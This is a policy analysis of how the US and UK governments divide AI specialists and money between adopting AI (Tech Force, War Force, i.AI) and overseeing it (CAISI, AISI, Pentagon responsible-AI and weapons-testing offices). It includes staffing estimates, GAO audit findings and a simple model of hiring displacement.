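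Almost everyone involved agrees that CAISI needs more money. NIST asked to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year (IFP gives the request as $27 million). A bipartisan House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million, though he had withdrawn an amendment to that effect. IFP estimated that the tasks the administration's AI plan gives CAISI would cost $84 million in total, or $26 million for a bare minimum.

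IFP also calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. That is a poor benchmark, because the cost of testing models does not rise with the size of the state. The $84 million estimate, which is close to what AISI gets, is more useful.

CAISI could also get more money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate about 70% of it. Doubling CAISI's appropriation would take a little over 1% of that money, so the centre's small budget is partly the choice of the department that runs it.

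CAISI publishes no headcount, so any staff figure is an estimate. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 such posts if it spent the money on nothing else, or 22 after IFP's allowances for computing, outside contracts and other overheads. With $15 million, it could pay for about 43 posts, or 33 after those allowances.

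A second estimate comes from a comparison with Britain's AISI, which Transformer reported in July had more than three times CAISSI's staff. CAISSI had at most 33 or so people if that figure counts only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, and could have had more if it counts everyone at AISI. A range of 20 to 45 covers the estimates from both methods. With six teams, each would have about three to seven people, to cover subjects as different as biological weapons and the hijacking of AI agents.

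The range could be too high or too low. CAISSI has had departures since the spring, and the White House planned to take three of its senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Three people would be a tenth of a staff of 30. But the centre also uses guest researchers and partners who would not be on its payroll. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, as the first product of a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships let a small team do more, although CAISSI staff still have to judge the quality of the partner's tests.

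### Two directors gone and no vacancies

In December 2025, CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in joining as employees, guest researchers or partners, and said it was expanding to carry out seventeen tasks from the administration's AI plan, as Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported. By the following autumn, CAISI's careers page carried the notice "not hiring at this time" under all six teams.

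NIST last updated that page on 30 September 2026, and the notices were still there in mid-November. The date is little evidence of when recruitment stopped, because the order to replace "AI" with "SI" had come the day before and the update may have changed only the wording. The Applied Systems team still takes researchers through a National Academies scheme with application rounds in February and August, but this is a small opening and hardly a route into frontier testing.

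The centre lost two directors in the months between. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him after four days, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, took over the same month and resigned in July. A department official said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head, and officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In November ABC News reported that the post still had no permanent holder.

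These departures could make recruitment harder. An acting head with a whole agency to run has little time to choose specialists or persuade them to take a pay cut. Burns's removal may also have led other researchers at frontier developers, who are among the people best able to do this work, to think that their employer's politics could count against them. Both effects are plausible, but no one has measured either.

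Lack of money is a simpler and probably better explanation for the absence of vacancies. CAISSI took down its job adverts, or never put them up, in the same year that its loan ran out and the administration asked Congress to more than double its funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that experts in testing models are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. That is surely true, but it can't explain the lack of adverts, because an organisation that can't fill its posts keeps advertising them. All six teams may be full, but the administration would be unlikely to request such an increase for a centre that already had every post it needed.

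The centre is still operating. According to Transformer, it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, but its recent output on NIST's website includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

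### The two sides compared

| Measure | Figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force, goal for first cohort | 1,000 people | Due September 2026 | LawAI |
| Tech Force, hired | About 200 | May 2026 | FedScoop |
| Tech Force, onboarded | 10 | May 2026 | FedScoop |
| Tech Force, onboarded | About 60 | June 2026 | FedScoop |
| Tech Force, onboarded | About 500 | 17 November 2026 | FedScoop |
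| CAISSI, yearly appropriation | $10 million | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| CAISSI, funds including the loan | About $15 million | Fiscal year 2026 | IFP |
| CAISSI, staff | 20 to 45 (estimate) | 2026 | Calculated from IFP and Transformer |
| CAISSI, teams recruiting | None of six | 30 September 2026, same in mid-November | NIST |
| CAISSI, directors who left | Two | April and July 2026 | Transformer, Bennet |

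On these figures, Tech Force has between 11 and 25 people for every one at CAISSI, but the two groups are not directly comparable. Tech Force includes engineers who do no AI work and others who work for the military, and most of its people are beginners, while CAISSI's are mainly specialists. Some CAISSI staff do work other than frontier oversight, and other agencies do some of the testing.

Even if only one in five Tech Force engineers worked on AI for a civilian agency, more people would work on adoption than on oversight. Those engineers would number 100, more than twice the highest estimate for CAISSI. The two groups would be roughly equal only if other civilian agencies together had as many people testing frontier models as CAISSI. But a fair count would also include everyone else who works on AI adoption in the civilian government, from GSA's buyers to the data scientists already in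 each department, and the adoption group would again be much larger.

The ratio is a better guide to new jobs than to existing ones. Tech Force was adding nearly 90 people a month in the second half of 2026, while CAISSI was advertising no jobs. An AI specialist seeking a civilian government job that autumn would have found work far more easily in adoption than in oversight.

The gap is also likely to persist because the two are funded differently. Assuming a Tech Force engineer costs an agency $200,000 a year, 500 of them cost $100 million, the sum Obernolte wanted for CAISSI and could not get. Nobody had to ask Congress for the Tech Force money, because each agency found its share in an existing budget. A department that wants three more engineers can decide by itself to hire them, while CAISSI has to persuade Congress or its parent department and has so far persuaded neither.

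## Where do AI specialists in defence go?

Almost all the AI specialists the Pentagon publicly sought to hire in 2026 are meant to put AI to use. In February 2026, the division that oversees how responsibly the Pentagon uses AI had filled only three of its ten posts. Outsiders cannot work out the full split between specialists who use AI and those who oversee its use, because the Pentagon has not identified its AI specialists.

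### A strategy built on speed

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called for an "AI-first" force in a memo issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wanted commanders to redesign how they plan and fight around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

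Hegseth gave CDAO, the Pentagon's AI adoption office, seven "pace-setting projects" to support. They include faster simulations, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles. Each project has one accountable leader, and some of its intended users had to demonstrate it for the first time within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects of its own, which spread the demand for engineers far beyond CDAO.

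GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, is the project with the most potential users. It opened with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified data, and in May CDAO expected to add other models within months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Pentagon didn't need to train a model for this, but it does need people to keep the models up to date. Hegseth wants the newest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. In that time, someone has to connect the new model to military networks, get security approval and check that tools built on the old model still work. Most of this is work for software engineers rather than AI researchers.

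The memo also required every part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI roles and to submit an AI hiring plan within 60 days (by about 10 March). Those plans would be the best guide to defence demand for AI specialists, but they do not appear to be public.

The incentives to hire testers are weaker. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and slow hiring, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Hiring more testers would be one way to remove the delay, since a larger team would finish sooner. But under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission, and CDAO also has to report how fast the main projects deploy. A project leader with one vacancy therefore has a good reason to hire an engineer instead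 of a tester, unless poor testing would soon cause a mission to fail.

### CDAO moves down the hierarchy

CDAO had lost rank five months before the strategy gave it this work. It reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to speed up adoption by joining AI research to its use in the field.

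Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of CDAO's predecessor, said the move signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the office could now concentrate on delivering tools because it no longer had to run its own business operations. Mapes was defending his employer's decision, but the January strategy supports his view. It gave the office seven flagship projects, which suggests that leaders still wanted to use it. Shanahan's worry does have a precedent, however. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this weakened its influence. Congress later required its director to report to the secretary.

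### War Force has no published intake

On 30 June 2026 the Pentagon and OPM, the federal personnel agency, launched War Force, the military branch of the Tech Force programme. It recruits "forward deployed engineers", who work beside the people using their software, sometimes inside individual military units. Michael said the engineers were needed to carry out the AI strategy.

*Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization* reports that the advertised duties include connecting software securely, automating its testing and modernising the systems that deliver updates. The jobs pay $125,776 to $197,200 and last two years, which can be extended to four. Many are in Washington, and none are remote. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) described the recruits as young, but the posts are at GS-14, a senior federal grade. The top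 salary is about what the think tank IFP assumed for a technical post at CAISSI, the centre that tests frontier models.

OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* said the War Force campaign aimed to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants". DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort* reported this as hundreds of hires. OPM's wording is the better guide to the target, and a few hundred applicants might produce only a few dozen engineers.

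The number of War Force recruits who have started is unknown. In November, FedScoop reported a figure of about 500 Tech Force engineers but gave no separate count for War Force. Applications closed in July, and every recruit must be able to get a Secret or Top Secret clearance, which often takes months, so many who accepted offers may still have been waiting to start in mid-November.

Not every technical recruit will work on AI either. Another Pentagon vacancy under Tech Force, for a "mission engineer", is open until 22 December 2026. OPM's introduction refers to "top AI and engineering talent", but the listed duties do not mention AI. They are to write simulation code and judge how well proposed weapons would survive and hit their targets.

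War Force is also recruiting into a shrinking department. The Pentagon's civilian workforce, which numbers several hundred thousand, fell by 10.7% between December 2024 and January 2026. Some of the tens of thousands of people lost probably had skills that the AI strategy needs. A few hundred engineers on two-year terms would add new skills but replace little of the lost labour, and someone else will have to maintain their software after they leave.

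### Three people in ten posts

The best evidence on the Pentagon's own checks comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor. It examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The auditors read policies and plans, interviewed officials and surveyed ten defence components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI system or project each.

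A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the CDAO division that runs the programme, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026, only three were filled, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring after its move, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). So the reorganisation that Mapes credited with speeding up delivery also held back hiring for oversight.

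These ten posts are for internal AI governance. The vacancies show that checking can be understaffed in an organisation under orders to deploy quickly, but they don't measure oversight of frontier developers, and filling all ten would not add anyone to that work.

Three people is too low a count even for internal governance, because each component of the department appoints its own lead for responsible use and does its own checks. The central division writes guidance and provides tools. CDAO officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, but the three were never supposed to review them all. The division also had a mixed brief, which officials described as speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy barriers.

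A system like this depends on components sharing what they learn, but the main forum for doing so, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components said they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from other components while it was setting up its own governance. The council is meeting again, but without a charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI use.

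The survey answers were mixed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

- Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities.
- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment. Three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks. Four had not.
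- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

As GAO cautioned, ten hand-picked cases out of at least 378 can't show how common these gaps are. The components answered the survey between June and August 2025, several months before Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show whether the strategy weakened checks. If anything, it shows that checks were already patchy before the pressure to move faster began. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, also reported that officials admitted AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

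More staff would not have solved every problem. The Marine Corps told the auditors that tools for responsible use were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that companies disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. An internal reviewer can do little about this without the developer's help, but a frontier testing body with access to the developer could perhaps supply some of the missing information.

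GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email but does not appear to have given a date for carrying out either.

### Weapons testers lost most of their posts

The Pentagon made much deeper cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an older and larger group that independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Its reviews could cover weapons that use AI to recognise targets, as well as ordinary missiles and aircraft. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink and to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law.

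The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the posts to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber team went from ten posts to five and back up to nine, while the team for land and amphibious weapons fell from 19 to four and only recovered to five. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, the unit whose title came closest to mentioning AI.

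The office's workload fell more slowly than its staff. It had 265 weapons programmes on its oversight list in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. That is roughly two programmes per authorised post before the cuts and nearly four after the partial recovery. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing, but the office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had to cover kinds of warfare they did not know well.

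The office's coverage is thinnest among the projects the Pentagon is moving fastest. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects being fast-tracked to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The auditors didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts, so the harm remains a risk rather than an established result.

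Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. The 96 posts can account for little of that, so most of the saving presumably comes from contractors, whose support the order ended within seven days. Hegseth also argued in a November 2025 speech that the Pentagon should accept more risk when it buys weapons in order to reduce the risk to troops who would otherwise wait for them. That is a serious argument if testing causes much of the delay, but the order came without the analysis needed to judge it. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in an August letter that Congress had still not received any. Congress had also asked the testing office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the budget's passage, but the office had not done so as of May.

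This too is evidence about checks on the state's own equipment. It can't show how many AI specialists lost their jobs, because most of the testers worked on ships, aircraft and other conventional systems.

### The Pentagon cannot count its AI workforce

No count exists of everyone who builds or buys AI for the armed forces, so their number can't be compared with the number of these checkers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-24-105645, December 2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI roles, but it had not marked those roles in its personnel databases or made anyone responsible for doing so. A personnel officer could therefore look up how many computer scientists the department had, but not how many of them worked on AI.

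Without that count, nobody can tell how many AI specialists the Pentagon lacks, or what share of those it has are War Force recruits. Even a complete count would leave out engineers at contractors such as Palantir.

None of GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce or Responsible AI has been fully carried out:

| Recommendation | Made | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce | December 2023 | Open. The Pentagon expects to finish by March 2027 |
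| Set a timeline for identifying it | December 2023 | Open. The Pentagon planned to mark AI roles in its databases by September 2026 |
| Bring the Pentagon's personnel plan into line with its other plans on AI staff | December 2023 | Open, partly addressed |
| Give the Responsible AI council a charter | October 2026 | Open. The Pentagon agrees |
| Address the Responsible AI division's staffing needs | October 2026 | Open. The Pentagon agrees |

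The Pentagon promised the first two dates in August 2024 and said it would need more money to complete the timeline. By September 2025 it had given the auditors no further update, and Bot Mutiny reports that the earlier workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on those recommendations. The September 2026 deadline has passed with no public sign that the database work is complete.

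### Britain offers only a loose comparison

The UK's Ministry of Defence has a Defence AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI much as CDAO does, and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory employs AI researchers. There does not seem to be a public count of the AI specialists in either, or a recruitment figure to compare with War Force's. Most of them would belong on the adoption side, with some in internal governance, because Britain's frontier testing body, AISI, is outside the ministry. Leaving defence out therefore understates Britain's adoption workforce, and a fair comparison has to leave it out of the American total as well.

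## Do adoption and oversight compete for the same people and money?

Adoption and oversight probably compete very little at present. More AI specialists work on adoption in both countries, but that doesn't show that adoption took them away from oversight. In the United States, CAISI has no open posts, so Tech Force can't be taking applicants from it. In Britain, AISI and i.AI want some of the same engineers and offer some of them the same pay, but the numbers are small. Adoption and oversight both face stronger competition from frontier developers. In the United States, competition between the two would increase if Congress funded new posts at CAISI.

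### People, budget, permission and attention

Competition for people is the most obvious worry, because a specialist can hold only one full-time job. The best evidence would be a record of candidates who turned down oversight jobs for adoption jobs. If oversight posts took longer to fill after an adoption programme opened, that would also suggest competition, though rising company pay could also explain the delay. Neither government seems to publish data on either. Press accounts of AISI's recruits describe people who gave up jobs or pay packages at technology companies, not offers from i.AI. In the clearest American case of one part of government taking staff from oversight, the White House, rather than an adoption programme, plans to move three senior CAISSI officials.

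Adoption and oversight would compete for money if a single decision could cut one to fund the other. That could have happened in Britain, where AISI and i.AI had the same parent department until 2026. But i.AI left more than half its 2024-25 budget unspent, so AISI's funding is very unlikely to have limited i.AI's work. In the United States, agencies pay for Tech Force engineers from their own budgets, while most of CAISI's money comes through NIST, so cancelling a Tech Force post at Veterans Affairs would not free any money for CAISI.

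American funding for the two overlaps in at least two places. The Technology Modernization Fund, which lent CAISSI $10 million, also lends to agencies for ordinary computer systems. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, is also a Tech Force host. If it took ten engineers at $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million, which would pay for almost six technical posts at CAISSI at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a post. This assumes the department could legally move the money.

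A team can also have money and good applicants but no permission to hire. Adoption and oversight would compete for permission only if they shared a limit, such as a cap on the Commerce Department's headcount under which each new engineer took a place an evaluator could have had. There is no public sign that Tech Force and CAISI share such a cap. But the administration has been selective about where it lets the workforce grow again after the 2025 cuts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* lists the federal personnel agency's new schemes: Tech Force and its extension into cybersecurity, a shared list of project managers, and a network for early-career staff in five kinds of job. None is meant for testing frontier models.

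Ministers' attention may be the hardest of the four to share, because a larger budget doesn't give a prime minister more time. Both British units advertise their closeness to Downing Street. A delay to an oversight decision while the same people dealt with adoption would be evidence of competition. CAISSI had no permanent director between July and November 2026, while Tech Force grew from about 60 engineers to 500. This is weak evidence, though, because the Commerce Department fills the director's post and the personnel agency runs Tech Force. A dispute about who should lead CAISSI would explain the delay just as well.

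### A simple model of displacement

Displacement is the number of oversight posts left unfilled because suitable people took adoption jobs. To estimate it, start with the number of adoption hires. Multiply by the share who could do oversight work, and then by the share of those people who would have taken an oversight job if the adoption job had not existed. This gives the number of people whom oversight lost. Displacement cannot be larger than the number of funded oversight vacancies, because nobody can fill a post that does not exist. In symbols:

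Displacement = min(V, H × a × w)

Here H is the number of adoption hires, a is the share of those hires who could do oversight, w is the share of that group who would have taken an oversight job, and V is the number of funded vacancies.

Tech Force had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026. Nobody has measured how many of them could do oversight work, or how many of those would have taken an oversight job. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares are 10% (50 people) and 20% of those 50. Oversight would then lose ten people to Tech Force if CAISSI had posts for them. With no open posts, displacement is zero, because the ten would have stayed in their old jobs or found others outside CAISSI. Money or permission limits the centre's size, so closing Tech Force would not add any evaluators.

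Now suppose that CAISSI had 20 funded vacancies. Displacement would rise to ten, and half the new posts would stay empty. The result depends heavily on the two shares:

| Case | Able to do oversight | Of those, would have taken it | People lost | Displacement with no vacancies | Displacement with 20 vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
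| High | 25% | 40% | 50 | 0 | 20 |

If one engineer in five could do the work, and one in five of those would have taken a post, all 20 posts would stay empty. Those proportions do not sound extreme.

The model probably overstates displacement, however, because it assumes that CAISSI has no other suitable applicants. If 15 good candidates who had never considered Tech Force applied, only five posts would be left for the ten missing people, so displacement would be five. With 20 such candidates, it would be zero. The middle figure of ten is therefore the maximum for those shares.

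In another respect, the model understates how much hiring for adoption can harm oversight, because it treats suitable people as interchangeable. In a team of three to seven, losing the only person who understands a particular kind of attack weakens the team by more than the drop in headcount.

The figure of zero displacement also applies only to today. Most of the 500 engineers started in the second half of 2026, so they would still be in the middle of two-year terms if Congress paid for 20 evaluators in 2027. They could resign to join CAISSI, but some who would have applied if they weren't already serving a term would probably stay to finish their projects.

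In Britain, AISI has vacancies, so i.AI may be taking some people who would otherwise work there. If a quarter of i.AI's 60 or so staff could work at AISI, and half of those would have done so, AISI has lost seven or eight people to i.AI. Even on these fairly generous assumptions, that is less than a tenth of AISI's technical staff.

### How far the job adverts overlap

Job adverts are the best public evidence of whether shares like these are realistic. CAISI has no live adverts, but NIST describes the centre's staff on its careers page.

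| | i.AI | Tech Force | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Mostly senior engineers | GS-14, a senior grade, with one year of relevant experience | Five pay levels | No grades given |
| Research record | Stress on building and shipping | None required | Needed for research posts | Stress on scientific rigour |
| Top pay | £115,000 | $200,000 | £145,000 | Not given (IFP assumed $195,200) |
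| Nationality | Civil service rules in at least one advert | US citizens and nationals | Almost any, for technical posts | US citizens |
| Clearance | Security Check (SC) | Depends on agency | Depends on post | Not given |
| Location | London, Bristol, Manchester | Mainly Washington area | Mainly London | Washington, San Francisco |

Tech Force advertised for software engineers on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, at GS-14, a senior grade, but asked for only a year of relevant experience, which could include internships, volunteering and student organisations. Applicants did not need a degree (Smith, 2025, *You can make up to $200K working in Trump's new 'Tech Force'*), but they had to pass a coding test. CAISI's staff include AI research scientists, biological security experts and measurement specialists. A good young software engineer would suit some of its work, such as building the infrastructure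 for large evaluations, but would not be an obvious candidate for most of its teams.

The overlap is greater in cybersecurity. In a USAJOBS advert that closed in June 2026, Tech Force asked cybersecurity applicants for experience of leading vulnerability assessments and tested them on threat detection. CAISI's cyber team also needs people who understand how attackers find and use weaknesses, but it studies what a model can do to a network, while Tech Force specialists defend their own agency's network. Setting aside how quickly either group could learn the rest of the job, a share of 10% may be too high for the software engineers and too low for the cybersecurity specialists.

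In Britain the overlap between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and i.AI is greatest among engineers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised an AISI research engineer post at £85,000 and listed "contributions to open-source software or published research outputs" and experience of deploying machine learning models among the experience it wanted. i.AI publishes much of its code, so an engineer there could have a strong application without an academic paper. AISI's research posts are harder to enter. In its *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling future AI agents, AISI asked for "hands-on AI research experience" and for candidates' own ideas about how to understand agents that misbehave.

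The AI Security Institute (AISI) can pay general engineers more than i.AI can. In July 2026 i.AI offered a *Senior Full Stack Engineer* in London a base salary starting at £61,620 and an allowance of up to £20,100, for a total of at most £88,670 at the top of the base range. One AISI pay level starts at the same base but adds an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380, so the total is at least £105,000. This advantage disappears for AI specialists. A repost of i.AI's *Head of Applied AI Engineering* advert lists £105,000 to £115,000, the same as that AISI level. If i.AI takes people from AISI, higher pay is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and those people are more likely to be AI engineers than web developers.

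Nationality rules make the British pools more separate than the American ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. A machine learning researcher from Brazil could therefore be a candidate for AISI but not for an i.AI post under the ordinary rules, so hiring that person would not take a candidate away from i.AI. Vetting reduces this advantage somewhat, since SC clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, but not every AISI post needs it.

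CAISSI requires citizenship, and Tech Force effectively does too, which excludes the many AI researchers working in America who are foreign. Both therefore recruit from the same restricted group. Location reduces the overlap a little, because CAISSI has an office in San Francisco, near most of the leading American developers, while Tech Force's general adverts are for jobs around Washington.

The employers also appeal to different tastes. On the Department of War's *Build with us* page, the Pentagon's AI office says it wants people who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks". AISI promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". An engineer who is excited by the Pentagon's offer may be put off by AISI's. Adverts cannot show how many people would be happy with either, but the difference is a reason to keep the model's second share, for willingness, well below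 half.

### Frontier developers are the stronger rival

The pay gap between government and AI companies is larger than the gap between adoption and oversight jobs within government. The top Tech Force salary is about $5,000 more than IFP assumed for a technical post at CAISSI. OpenAI's starting salary for software engineers, about $238,000, is at least $38,000 more than either, and the gap is far larger for experienced researchers. The $5,000 difference is unlikely to matter much to someone deciding whether to take such a large pay cut to work in government.

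The British government can close only part of the pay gap, even with a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. AISI's top salary of £145,000 consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 technical allowance. At recent exchange rates, the total is still well below OpenAI's starting salary.

Oversight bodies also compete with AI companies for the people they need most. Frontier developers want researchers who can design new tests of a model's hacking ability, while i.AI mostly wants people who can build reliable tools for councils. If CAISI struggled to fill 20 vacancies, salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI would be a more likely cause than Tech Force.

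Pay would not explain everything, because CAISI and AISI have both attracted people from those same companies. But people who make that move have usually already decided to accept less money for a particular kind of work. They seem less likely than most to take a job modernising a benefits system just because its recruiter reached them first.

### Adoption programmes may enlarge the pool

The opposite argument is that hiring for adoption helps oversight. A programme like Tech Force may persuade technologists to consider government for the first time, force agencies to fix slow hiring, and produce experienced staff who can later move to a testing body.

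More people want government technology jobs than there are places. In 2024 the US Digital Corps received more than 2,000 applications for its 70 two-year fellowships (GSA, 2024). Many of the unsuccessful applicants were probably unsuitable for frontier testing, but an oversight body with vacancies could have invited the best of them to apply.

Fixing the federal hiring process could help oversight at CAISSI as much as ending competition from Tech Force would. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, reports that only 51% of jobs posted on USAJOBS lead to a hire. At that rate, about ten of 20 CAISSI posts would go unfilled even without competition from Tech Force, the same number as in the middle case of the displacement model. The comparison is rough, since the 51% covers every kind of federal job and agencies may withdraw some adverts for other reasons.

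Tech Force's shared lists are one possible remedy, since they let agencies choose from the same tested applicants for up to a year. Kupor, the personnel agency's director, has called this a "model for more centralized, efficient hiring across government". CAISSI could in principle save months by using such a list. But the lists also create competition between agencies, because a cybersecurity candidate who accepts one agency's provisional offer leaves the list for all the others. LawAI warned that smaller or less well-known agencies could lose out, and suggested matching candidates to agencies centrally, much as newly qualified doctors are matched to American hospitals. Without a similar system, a centre as small as CAISSI might lose the people it wants to larger departments.

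Tech Force's additions to the pool have to be weighed against departures from government. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) cites official data showing that nearly 20,000 technology employees left their federal roles in 2025. That is 40 times the number of engineers Tech Force had brought in by November 2026. In *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, the Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw complained that the administration had spent the previous year "firing or forcing out" thousands of such workers. Few of those who left can have been AI specialists, so the figure does not measure the loss of potential evaluators. But Tech Force has so far replaced only a small share of the people who left, and the pool is probably smaller than it was at the start of 2025.

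### Most Digital Corps fellows stay in government

Alumni can help oversight only if they stay in government or come back. The US Digital Corps offers the best test of this, and its results are encouraging. When the first cohort finished in June 2024, GSA reported that 97% had stayed for the full two years and that 95% of graduates planned to take career civil service jobs. A firmer figure comes from Kuang (2026), who reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of that summer's 71 graduates, about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government roles.

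The 2026 result is particularly relevant to AI because most of those graduates must have joined in August 2024, in a cohort for which GSA had planned 50 fellows in AI and related work. They also stayed through a bad period for federal technologists. In February 2025 the administration dismissed some of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a separate scheme for more experienced people, according to FedScoop's report on that scheme's latest class. Kuang runs the Digital Corps and has every reason to present it well, but a retention rate is harder to exaggerate than a description of the fellows' achievements.

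Tech Force may keep a smaller share of its people in government than the Digital Corps did. GSA employed the Digital Corps fellows itself and lent them to agencies, so they still had an employer if one agency ran short of money. Tech Force engineers depend on the agency that pays them, can stay for at most four years, and have no right to another federal job afterwards. The managers on leave from technology companies may intend to go back. If 87% of the 500 engineers stayed in government, there would be 435 alumni, compared with 250 if 50% stayed.

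Staying in government also does not necessarily mean moving into oversight. The Digital Corps graduates who presented their work at the 2026 ceremony had rebuilt a website for approved cloud services, modernised a medical research archive and made a dashboard on organ transplants. These projects are useful, but none involves frontier models. GSA's announcement lists NIST among the host agencies for the 2026 Presidential Innovation Fellows, but there is no indication that any of them went to CAISI.

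Oversight would gain more people than it lost if a small share of Tech Force alumni later moved to it. In the middle case, with 20 vacancies, Tech Force left CAISSI with ten fewer people. If 435 engineers stayed in government, about one in 43 would have to move to oversight to replace them. They would already know how agencies work, and some would have clearances. But most of their first terms end in 2028, so CAISSI would have to wait about two years for people it could have used immediately.

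Congress may make it easier for federal tech fellows to stay in government. On 16 November 2026, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* on a new House bill linked to Walkinshaw. The bill's sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, though a member could reintroduce it.

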